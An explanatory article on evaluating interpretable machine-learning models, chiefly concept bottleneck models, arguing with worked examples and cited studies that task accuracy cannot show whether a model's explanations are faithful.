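# Evaluating models built to be interpretable: why task benchmarks miss explanation quality

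## Models built to be interpretable, and what a good explanation is

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how people can understand what a model computes. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps. A person who reads those steps learns almost nothing about why the input produced that output. Researchers therefore look for explanations, which are shorter accounts of how the model reached its output, written in terms a person knows.

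Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a system does not need explanations if its mistakes have no serious consequences or if long study and use have tested it well enough. They give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Explanations are needed when developers cannot write down in advance everything they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or every form of discrimination that a lender's model should avoid. A person who can see the model's reasons can at least check whether they are sound.

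### Explanations built in and explanations added later

Post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to a finished model. One such method hides parts of the input and records how much the output changes. Another trains a probe, a small extra classifier that detects a concept such as "bone spur" from the network's internal activity. An interpretable-by-design model, which many researchers call intrinsically or inherently interpretable, has its explanatory parts built in before training starts.

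*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (April 2026), uses a causal test for intrinsic interpretability. A model passes if its interpretable parts lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) discusses designs that illustrate the test. Suppose a network grades the severity of arthritis from a knee x-ray and also displays whether the x-ray shows a bone spur. If two separate branches compute the grade and the bone-spur reading from the same image, a doctor who overwrites the reading doesn't change the grade. The display then fails the test, even though it looks like an explanation and came from the same training run as the grade. If the grade depends only on the bone-spur reading and a few others like it, overwriting the reading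 can change the grade, and the model passes.

A hybrid design feeds both the readings and the raw image into the final step, which creates a side channel, a route from image to grade that bypasses the readings. Overwriting the bone-spur reading still has an effect, but the side channel may carry its own information about the bone spur, so the doctor can't be sure the edit fully replaces that finding. Gao and colleagues class such hybrids as intrinsic designs that give up part of the match between explanation and computation for better performance.

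The test shows where the explanatory parts are, but not whether a person can understand them or whether their labels are right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, the weights a language network uses to combine information from different words. Some researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

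### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its output in two steps. A network *g* takes the input *x* and produces a list of values *c* = *g*(*x*), one for each concept that people named in advance. A second part, *f*, takes only that list and produces the output, so the whole model is *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The list is called a bottleneck because the input can affect the output only through the concept values.

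Koh and colleagues tried the design on knee x-rays and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. For the birds they used 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, among them wing colour and beak shape. Their *g* was a standard image-recognition network, and their *f* was a single linear layer, which gives each species a weighted sum of the concept values (plus a constant, left out here):

score(species) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₁₂c₁₁₂

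The species with the highest score is the model's output.

A toy example with invented numbers has two species and three concepts. Male northern cardinals and male summer tanagers are both red, but only the cardinal has a crest and a black face. The photograph shows a cardinal with its crest flat, and *g* produces the values in the second column.

| Concept | Value | Weight for cardinal | Points for cardinal | Weight for tanager | Points for tanager |
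|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wings | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Crest | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Black face | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | | 2.8 |

The tanager scores higher, 2.8 to 2.3. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives it 62%. A birder can see why in the table. The red wings add 3.6 points to the tanager's score, and the low crest value removes most of the 3 points that a visible crest would have added to the cardinal's. The birder knows that the crest is there but lying flat, and so sets its value to 1. The cardinal's score rises to 0.9 + 3.0 + 0.8 = 4.7, the tanager's falls to 3.6 − 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.2, and the output changes to cardinal, at 97%.

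Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. It takes more care on real data. In some of their bird models, *f* receives unbounded scores instead of values between 0 and 1, so they replace a score with a low or high value from the training data (the 5th or 95th percentile). They also edit related attributes together, since a bird whose wing is red should not keep a high value for "black wing".

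Training a CBM requires examples labelled with both the right answer and the right concept values. The developer can train *g* and *f* separately, with *f* learning from the true concepts, or train *g* first and then fit *f* to the values that *g* produces. A third option is to train both at once, minimising the error on the final answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ is a number the developer chooses. If λ is too small, the concept values stop matching the concepts they are named after. In one joint model for the knee x-rays, with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the final grades slightly less accurate.

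The table shows exactly how a CBM calculates the species from the concept values. The meaning of those values is uncertain, because *g* is an ordinary opaque network and the value under "crest" is whatever *g* learned to put there. A concept's value can therefore carry information that its name does not describe, a problem called leakage. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) gives the example of a "curved beak" value that tracks cues to the species elsewhere in the picture.

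### Additive models, prototype networks and weight-sparse transformers

An additive model gives each input feature its own function and adds up the results: F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on. In a model of patient risk, a doctor could plot the function for age as a curve and read off what age contributes to any patient's score. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate neural network for each function.

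A prototype network compares parts of an image with patches it picked from the training images. In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 for similarity to a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for similarity to a Brewer's sparrow's head. The network uses weighted sums of such scores to choose the species.

Weight-sparse transformers apply the idea to the type of network behind current language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, an OpenAI team separate from the survey's, force most of the network's weights to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person can trace the small circuit behind a simple behaviour. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers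 Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights.

Models built to be interpretable explain their outputs in different units, such as named concepts, curves, image patches or circuits. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted early on that counting these units allows a comparison between two models of the same kind, but that it is unclear how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes.

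### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

Researchers judge an explanation by at least three qualities. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reports what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is how much it helps a person do a task, such as predicting the model's output or catching its errors. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats the three as complementary and argues that plausibility and usefulness are not enough, because a readable and persuasive explanation can still misreport the model's decision process.

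Papers use different terms for these properties. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses "fidelity" for faithfulness and adds consistency, meaning that small changes to the input should not produce a very different explanation. It also defines plausibility more narrowly, as the overlap between the region an explanation highlights and the region an expert has marked, so that a computer can score it.

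One of their examples shows how an explanation can have one of these qualities and lack another. A flawed classifier ignores the tumour and uses patient information in the background of the image to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. A complete log of the arithmetic that leads from those background pixels to the output would be perfectly faithful, but it would not convince anyone or help with anything. Suppose a radiologist instead receives a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the important regions, and it highlights the tumour. This explanation is plausible but false, and it hides the flaw that the radiologist needs to know about.

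A pattern of speckles next to an image could be useful without explaining the classifier's output. Suppose a separate program, which can estimate when the classifier is wrong, makes the speckles dense for doubtful outputs and sparse for safe ones. A radiologist who has learned the pattern will overrule the classifier at the right times, even though nobody would mistake the speckles for a reason and they contain no information about the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a similar system for text, with a heat map that marks random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, although every map is false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance by users is no evidence of faithfulness.

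A truthful heat map of the flawed classifier would highlight the background information. The overlap measure would rate this map as implausible, because no expert would mark that region. The map would be very useful to a developer looking for the flaw, but perhaps less so to a radiologist with a patient waiting, so anyone who claims an explanation is useful has to specify the user and the task.

These cases are constructed, but experiments also show that improving one of these qualities doesn't always improve the others. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares ways of training image models to rely on the intended part of the picture. Two of the training methods improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity. A third could make a model more robust to changes in a misleading shortcut in the data, while lowering the fidelity of its explanations. Even when fidelity is high, an explanation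 can be accurately describing a model that relies on the wrong evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's real reasoning. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

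### Trusted and trustworthy explanations

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the model. Either can exist without the other. The paper points out that developers conflate the two when they say, as they often do, that explanations should increase trust. A model is trustworthy with respect to a stated contract, such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race, if it can fulfill that contract.

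They call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it. A user might trust a diagnostic tool because of its polished interface, and may often be right, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user's trust would not change, so it was never warranted. This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure trust, change the model's real quality, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

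Researchers could run the same experiment on explanations by replacing faithful ones with false ones of the same style and length. If people trust both equally, their trust comes from the style.

Users' trust alone is weak evidence of explanation quality. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and users' trust, which corresponds to roughly 4% of the variation. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. A stronger correlation would not necessarily mean better explanations because, as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues note, a good explanation of an untrustworthy model should make people trust the model less.

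### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to real use. Their most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researchers check whether the explanations lead to better results, such as more errors found. Explanations written by human colleagues are an important baseline. Such a study directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it takes a lot of effort and the time of highly trained people.

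Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Participants may see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the photograph of the cardinal above, the right answer before the birder's edit is "tanager", because that is what the model outputs. In counterfactual simulation, participants say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For the same photograph, "a higher crest value" would be a good answer. This level of evaluation suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best when they have little time.

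Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a number computed from the model, such as the depth of a decision tree or the count of nonzero weights in a linear model, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, without testing it on people. This takes little effort, and it makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks what people understand. It can also be the only option when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI use the number of connections in a circuit, which they acknowledge is only a proxy. To check that the circuits made sense, they also interpreted three of them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit.

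Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a paper's claim should match its level of evaluation. Researchers who claim that their model helps doctors need to test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. If they claim only to have made a model sparser, measuring its sparsity is enough.

The levels do not match the three qualities exactly. Measuring usefulness requires people, and for medical devices Lago and colleagues accept only studies with medical professionals. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people or by computing overlap with expert markings. Faithfulness tests do not involve people, but unlike sparsity counts, they are not a substitute for human judgement.

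To save money, Lago and colleagues put the cheap tests first: consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity. Only methods that pass go on to a study with medical experts. This order can eliminate a truthful method because of a flaw in the classifier. In their own example, the classifier relies on background information, so a method that truthfully highlighted that information would score badly on plausibility and could be removed before anyone measured its fidelity.

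In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) try to define interpretability in a way that would lead to measures of it. They set three requirements for a model to be interpretable to a particular user. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user, the concepts must fully determine the output, and the way the model combines them must be simple enough for that user to follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the third requirement even if every condition is clear. A strict CBM meets the second by construction, but its architecture does not guarantee the other two. The number of weights a user would have to follow rises from six in the toy table to 22,400 in the full bird model, which has 112 concepts and 200 species.

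No such definition is generally accepted. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to measure it. Nine years later, the survey by Gao and colleagues reports that there is still no rigorous, widely accepted definition of intrinsic interpretability (the kind a model has by design) and no accepted metric for it. Most evaluations rely on proxies such as sparsity and modularity, which do not reliably reflect whether people can understand the model. For example, a sparse network can still contain features that respond to several unrelated things. Even a built-in explanation may look plausible but misstate how the model reached its output, so it needs a separate check.

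## Why task benchmarks cannot measure explanation quality

A task benchmark is a set of inputs with known right answers, and a model's score is how often its outputs match them. Because CBMs classify from concept values, researchers have often treated a high score as evidence that the model learned something meaningful about the concepts. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) rejects this reasoning because a model can classify about as well from concept values that mean nothing.

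### A task score depends only on the outputs

The score of a model M on n test examples is an average:

score(M) = [s(M(x₁), y₁) + … + s(M(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer, and s is a rule for marking one output. For accuracy, s is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. The formula depends on the model only through its outputs M(xᵢ). If a developer changes the inside of the model without changing those outputs, the score stays the same under any marking rule. If the same change turns a true explanation into a false one, nobody can use the score to tell the two apart.

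A larger or harder benchmark cannot distinguish two models that agree on every possible input. Such pairs are easy to construct with linear CBMs, which multiply a list of concept values *c* by a table of weights *W*.

### Swapping names and rotating concepts

The toy model gave the photograph of the cardinal 0.9 for red wings and 0.2 for crest, and classified it as a tanager. Suppose someone swaps the names "red wings" and "crest". The outputs stay the same for every photograph, because the names aren't used in the calculation. But the explanation now describes a bird with a prominent crest and hardly any red on its wings. It also presents the crest as the main reason for classifying the bird as a tanager, which has no crest.

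Corrections now have the wrong effect. A birder who sets "crest" to 1 actually raises the value for red wings from 0.9 to 1, and the tanager's lead grows from 0.5 to 0.8. If the birder instead notices that the wings are plainly red and sets "red wings" to 1, the model receives a high crest value and switches to cardinal, which is the right answer by accident.

There are more than 10¹⁸² ways to assign the full bird model's 112 concept names, and the model's accuracy is the same for all of them. A researcher with concept labels could catch a wrong assignment by checking the "crest" value against photographs of crested birds. But this check is separate from measuring task accuracy, and many recent CBMs use datasets without concept labels.

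The other change mixes the concepts together. A rotation matrix *R* turns a list of values into a new list of the same length, and its transpose *R*ᵀ turns it back, so *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity. Replace the concept values *c* with *Rc*, and the weights *W* with *WR*ᵀ. The scores do not change:

(W Rᵀ)(R c) = W (Rᵀ R) c = W c

Rotating the first two concepts of the toy model by 45 degrees replaces red wings and crest with (red wings − crest)/√2 and (red wings + crest)/√2. For the same photograph, the calculation becomes:

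| Concept | Value | Weight for cardinal | Points for cardinal | Weight for tanager | Points for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture A | 0.49 | −1.41 | −0.7 | 4.24 | 2.1 |
| Mixture B | 0.78 | 2.83 | 2.2 | 1.41 | 1.1 |
| Black face | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | | 2.8 |

The totals match the originals. Mixture A measures how far the redness of the wings exceeds the prominence of the crest, which no birder looks for. The explanation is false if the developer keeps the old names and meaningless if the developer removes them. Infinitely many rotations preserve the totals, and so does any other invertible matrix if its inverse replaces *R*ᵀ.

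Only the concept labels tie each value to its name, so training on the task alone does not rule these versions out. If a developer trains both parts of a CBM together and sets λ, the weight on the concept error, to zero, the original and rotated models have the same training error (unless the developer also penalises nonzero model weights).

### The Rashomon effect

Models can also score about the same without being exact copies, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well but may work differently inside. For example, one lending model might rely on income and another on gender, yet both make nearly the same decisions on the test data.

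A good explanation should reveal that difference. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) examined whether measures of explanation quality give higher scores to explanations that reveal it. The paper studied post-hoc explanations that give each input feature a number for its importance to one prediction.

Some of these measures have a weakness similar to that of a task score. They compare an explanation with a reference only by which features it includes, their order and their signs. For example, two models may make similar predictions with different weights on two features, 0.7 and 0.3 in one model and 0.5 and 0.3 in the other. Any given explanation gets the same score for both models, even though the first feature has 2.3 times the weight of the second in one and 1.7 times in the other.

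Rawal and colleagues then recreated an attack called fairwashing, using one dataset on lending and two on criminal justice. The attacker starts with a model that decides by gender or race, then modifies it to make the same decisions about real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, use to probe a model. LIME and SHAP then rank a harmless feature as most important.

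For each of ten modified models, the researchers created true explanations, which ranked gender or race first, and false ones, which ranked a harmless feature first. They checked whether each quality measure gave the true explanations a higher average score. A standard measure that alters the top-ranked feature and records the change in output failed this test for three models. Another, which alters the lowest-ranked features, failed for seven.

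Their own measure, AXE, succeeded for all ten. It takes the feature an explanation ranks highest, finds the people in the dataset with the most similar values for it, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for those people. For one lending model, the true explanations scored 1.00 and the false ones 0.68.

The test was fairly easy for AXE because each model based its decisions on a single feature. AXE also gives credit for any feature that predicts the output, even one the model ignores. If a model used race and the data included postcodes that closely correlated with race, an explanation that cited postcode would score well. The experiment still shows that a measure can separate true from false explanations when every task score is the same, provided it uses more information than whether outputs match the right answers.

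### Random concepts with high accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues tested CBMs whose concept values never had any meaning. Their CBMs start with a pretrained image network, which turns a photograph into a list *z* of *d* numbers, called features. A concept layer multiplies the features by a matrix *W*_c to get *k* concept values, and a final linear layer turns those values into class scores. In the random version, they filled *W*_c with random numbers and trained only the final layer.

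On the photographs of 200 bird species, this random model averaged 73.4% accuracy over six limits on the number of concepts per class. LF-CBM, an established method that uses concepts from a language model, averaged 69.1% under the same limits. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the model with meaningless concepts.

A wide bottleneck makes this possible. Each random concept value is a weighted sum of the *d* features, so *k* values give *k* equations in *d* unknowns. If *k* is at least *d*, the equations almost certainly determine every feature exactly. The final layer can then undo the random mixing and classify from the original features, much as the counter-rotated weights undid the rotation. Srivastava and colleagues prove this, and also give a bound for narrower bottlenecks. If a classifier on the original features has weights *w*, the best classifier on *k*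 random concepts reproduces its score with an average squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²  for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d.

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the squared length of the weight vector. On average, *k* random directions capture k/d of that squared length, which leaves the factor 1 − k/d. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reduce it to zero.

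Often far fewer random concepts are enough. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's features tend to vary together. If 512 features vary in only 50 independent directions, 50 random concepts can recover them all. For features that lie on a curved surface, the number needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of *d*. The argument assumes that real features lie on or near such a surface. Evidence supports this for common datasets, but it may not always hold.

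The researchers tested the prediction on three sets of photographs and one set of synthetic images. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Trained concept layers did only marginally better than random layers of the same width. The "post-hoc" in the paper's title means the concept layer is added to an already trained network. The output still depends on the concept values, so these models count as interpretable by design.

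Their synthetic images allowed a more direct check. Each image belongs to one of 36 classes and shows an object with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The researchers trained concept layers in several ways and measured accuracy twice. First they let the final layer learn from whatever values the concept layer produced. Then they replaced the final layer with the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes.

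| How the concept layer learned | Accuracy with a trained final layer | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, unrelated abstract patterns | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from the vision model DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from the vision-language model CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

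Random guessing would give about 3%. With the trained final layer, none of the failures showed in the task score, because the layer had learned to use the values whatever they meant. The correct rule, by contrast, works only if the value under "striped" indicates stripes. So a task score can be evidence about the concepts when someone fixes the final rule in advance, which requires a task with a known rule.

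The 4% result came from VLG-CBM, which Srivastava and colleagues proposed as a more faithful design. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the failure to Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural images and rarely recognised the concepts in geometric shapes on a white background. The result does not show that VLG-CBM does as badly on photographs of birds.

### Accuracy at a fixed number of concepts

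Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing CBMs only when they use equally few concepts. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer:

NEC = (nonzero weights in W) / (number of classes)

The toy model has six nonzero weights and two species, so its NEC is 3. To reach a lower target, a developer retrains the final layer with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, then removes the smallest remaining weights until the average reaches the target. Accuracy at a given NEC is called ANEC, so ANEC-5 is the accuracy at an NEC of 5. The researchers chose 5 because a person can inspect five concepts without much effort. ANEC-avg is the mean accuracy at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

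With the limit, the final layer can no longer fully undo the mixing, because five random sums cannot determine 512 features. A rotated model usually performs worse too, because rotation spreads a few large weights over many concepts, and the developer then has to remove most of the resulting weights.

| Dataset and image network | Random concepts, ANEC-5 / ANEC-avg | LF-CBM, ANEC-5 / ANEC-avg | VLG-CBM, ANEC-5 / ANEC-avg |
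|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes), CLIP | 67.6% / 77.5% | 84.1% / 85.4% | 88.6% / 88.6% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes), ResNet-50 | 41.5% / 62.0% | 60.3% / 67.9% | 73.2% / 74.0% |
| Birds (200 species), ResNet-18 | 68.9% / 73.4% | 53.5% / 69.1% | 75.8% / 75.8% |

At an NEC of 5, random concepts fall well behind on ImageNet, but on the bird dataset they score only 4.5 points below their average and beat LF-CBM by 15 points. The image network probably explains this, since a ResNet-18 without a bottleneck already identifies about 77% of the birds correctly. An ANEC-5 of 69% on this dataset is therefore not evidence of meaningful concepts, but readers can only know that if the paper also reports the score for random concepts.

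A low NEC also makes short explanations more faithful to the model's calculation. Many CBMs display only the five concepts with the largest contributions, even if the calculation uses hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of outputs for LF-CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, none of which had been trained with a limit on NEC. For VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5, it changed only 0.12%.

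### Why a low concept count is not enough

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) showed that meaningless concepts can pass this test. They replaced every concept name in VLG-CBM with a random phrase such as "bird pizza" and trained the model as usual on the bird photographs. It was nearly as accurate as the network without a bottleneck, while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

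The cause was the way VLG-CBM labels its training images. It assigns each concept to certain species in advance and runs the object detector for that concept only on photographs of those species. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the cardinal, only photographs of cardinals can get a positive label for it, so a concept layer that learns "bird pizza" learns to recognise cardinals. One such concept is enough to identify the species, so a limit of five concepts does not prevent the problem. When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector for every concept on every photograph, accuracy dropped for both real and random names, and real names did slightly better at low concept counts.

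They also changed how they count concepts. An NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in a model with three classes, which may be too few if a class varies a lot. Pineapples, for example, can be peeled or growing in a field. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average number of concepts needed to account for a set share of a class's score, usually 95%. It uses the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. In the toy model, the tanager's contributions have sizes 3.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Red wings account for 82% of the total, so one concept is enough to reach 80%, but reaching 95% takes all three.

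De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that NCC doesn't eliminate leakage either, since CBMs trained on random words still score far above chance. Changing the architecture may help. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes arranging small bottlenecks in a hierarchy to limit what random concepts can contribute. It reports that this design reached only 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random concepts, and that flat CBMs were more prone to leakage. But guessing would give 10%, so even the hierarchical model got a lot of accuracy from meaningless concepts.

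Some newer papers measure more than accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) plots the accuracy gap between its CBM and an ordinary network against the number of concepts, and reports the consistency of the concepts separately. On five of six datasets, its CBM used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier using the same concept dictionary. Consistency has to be measured separately because an inconsistent concept like "bird pizza" would still score very well on the accuracy plot.

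### What task scores do measure

Comparing accuracy shows how much performance an interpretable design loses. De Santis and colleagues started from an ordinary network that classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly. Their CBM, which takes its concepts from that network, reached 72.2% at an NCC of 5, and LF-CBM reached 62.2%. The difference between losing 4 percentage points and losing 14 matters to someone deciding whether to use such a model.

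Evaluations also need a task score because it is easy to build a useless model with perfect explanations. A program that outputs "tanager" for every photograph has an explanation that is true, complete and easy to understand, but it cannot tell one species from another. Faithful explanations of a less extreme but still inaccurate model can help a developer find its faults, but they are of little use to a birder who wants to know the species.

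If a strict CBM scores much lower than the same network without a bottleneck, either the concept values lack information that the task requires or the final layer is too simple to use it. A high score shows that the concept values carry enough information for the task, but not that they represent the concepts they are named after.

### A comparison of sixteen methods on tables of data

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, show how much a large comparison based on accuracy can establish. They tested interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets, 137 for predicting a number (regression) and 79 for choosing between two classes (classification). They tested nine methods on regression and seven on classification, including four on both, using more than 700,000 training runs.

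In regression, explainable boosting machines, which are additive models that can also include terms for pairs of features, came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was close behind, and a direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between them. Both stayed near the top when the researchers tested the models on a range of target values left out of training. Plain linear models did worse, especially on data with curved relationships.

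The methods showed no such order on classification. Explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped. The researchers also tried to predict the best method from dataset properties, such as size and how well a single feature separates the classes. This worked fairly well for regression and hardly at all for classification. They advise practitioners to train and compare several methods for classification problems.

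Ordinary decision tree algorithms choose one split at a time, while a method called GOSDT searches for the best small tree. In the study, GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes and were only slightly less accurate, but they took about 100 times as long to train.

These results can help someone choose a method by its accuracy, robustness and training time. They don't show how much worse interpretable models perform than black-box models, if at all, because the study included no black-box models. Billa and colleagues counted nonzero coefficients only to compare linear models with each other, and nodes only to compare trees with each other. They did not try to measure interpretability itself.

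The gap between accuracy and explanation quality matters most in classification, where a decision tree, a set of curves and a list of similar past cases can be almost equally accurate on the same data. The quality of the explanations could then reasonably decide which model to use, but accuracy is a poor guide to that quality. On CBX-Bench, a benchmark that uses AI judges, models rank differently by accuracy than by explanation. A hospital choosing between a tree and a set of curves would have to find out for itself which one its doctors understand better.

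## Testing whether an explanation reports what the model computes

Developers often describe interpretable-by-design models as faithful by construction, because the explanation is part of the calculation that produces the output. Gao and colleagues call this match between explanation and calculation structural fidelity. A CBM's design guarantees this match only for the step from concepts to output, because the network that produces the concept values is opaque.

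### The step that is exact

We can predict the effect of the birder's edit from the toy model's weights. Raising the crest value from 0.2 to 1 should add 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4 points to the cardinal's score, and it did. Predictions for every other edit to the concept values are also exact, because the final layer only multiplies and adds.

Some CBMs use a small neural network as the final step, and the explanation may then not match what the model computes. Suppose the network adds 2 points to the cardinal score only if the values for the crest and the black face both exceed 0.5. The photograph has values of 0.2 and 0.4, so raising either one alone adds nothing. An explanation with one contribution per concept would imply that raising both also adds nothing, but raising both above 0.5 would add 2 points.

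Even with a weighted sum, the match holds for edits to the concept values but not for edits to the photograph. If someone painted a raised crest onto the cardinal, *g* would process a new image, and the values for red wings and black face could change along with the value for the crest, which nobody can predict from the weights.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of faithfulness by construction into five conditions. The team works at Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B around a concept bottleneck. The table applies these conditions to the toy model.

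| Condition | What it requires | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The values in the explanation take part in computing the output | Met |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how an edit will change the output | Met exactly for scores |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the edited values | Depends on the training data |
| Interpretation | Each description matches what its value encodes | Not guaranteed |
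| Coverage | The values account for at least a set share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | Met, since there is no side channel |

Agreement has a formula:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δ is the change in a score when the model runs with the edit, Δ̂ is the change the explanation predicts, and ξ is the largest error allowed. For the birder's edit, both changes are 2.4, so the error is 0. In the small neural network example, Δ is 2 and Δ̂ is 0, so the explanation agrees with the model only if ξ is at least 2.

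Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage as semantic faithfulness. An additive bottleneck, one whose contributions are summed, provides nativeness and exact agreement but not interpretation. If a value named "sports" also encodes gender, the explanation still predicts the effect of every edit correctly, but its description of the value is incomplete.

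The conditions apply to a particular kind of explanation and set of edits. A model can meet them for explanations based on concepts but fail them for explanations based on input words, so calling it "faithful by construction" means little unless the developer names the kind of explanation. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that a person could understand every neuron of a model that meets all five conditions.

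### How a concept leaks information

Suppose that a CBM has to distinguish zebras from tigers and has only one concept, "striped". Both animals are striped, so the concept should be useless. But *g* gives zebras a value of 0.90 and tigers a value of 0.95. The output layer keeps the zebra's score at 0 and calculates the tiger's score as

score(tiger) = 100 × striped − 92.5

| Photograph | "Striped" | Tiger score | Output |
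|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.90 | −2.5 | Zebra, 92% |
| Tiger | 0.95 | 2.5 | Tiger, 92% |
| Zebra, after a person sets "striped" to 1 | 1.00 | 7.5 | Tiger, 99.9% |

The model classifies both animals correctly, and its concept accuracy is perfect because both values are far above 0.5, the usual cutoff for "yes". But if a person confirms that the zebra is striped, the model classifies it as a tiger. It makes the same mistake when the value is set to 0.95, which is within the range of values from training.

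Training *g* and *f* together rewards this behaviour. A model that gives both animals 0.95 has to guess between them. Compared with that model, the leaky one has a higher average concept error (0.08 rather than 0.05) but a lower task error (0.08 rather than 0.69), both measured by cross-entropy. The leak lowers the combined error unless the developer sets λ, the weight on the concept error, above about 23.

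Training the two parts one after the other does not solve the problem, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. A classifier that receives only the true concept values can do no better than 50% accuracy. They trained *g* on the concepts alone, then trained the final step on *g*'s probabilities, and reached 69%.

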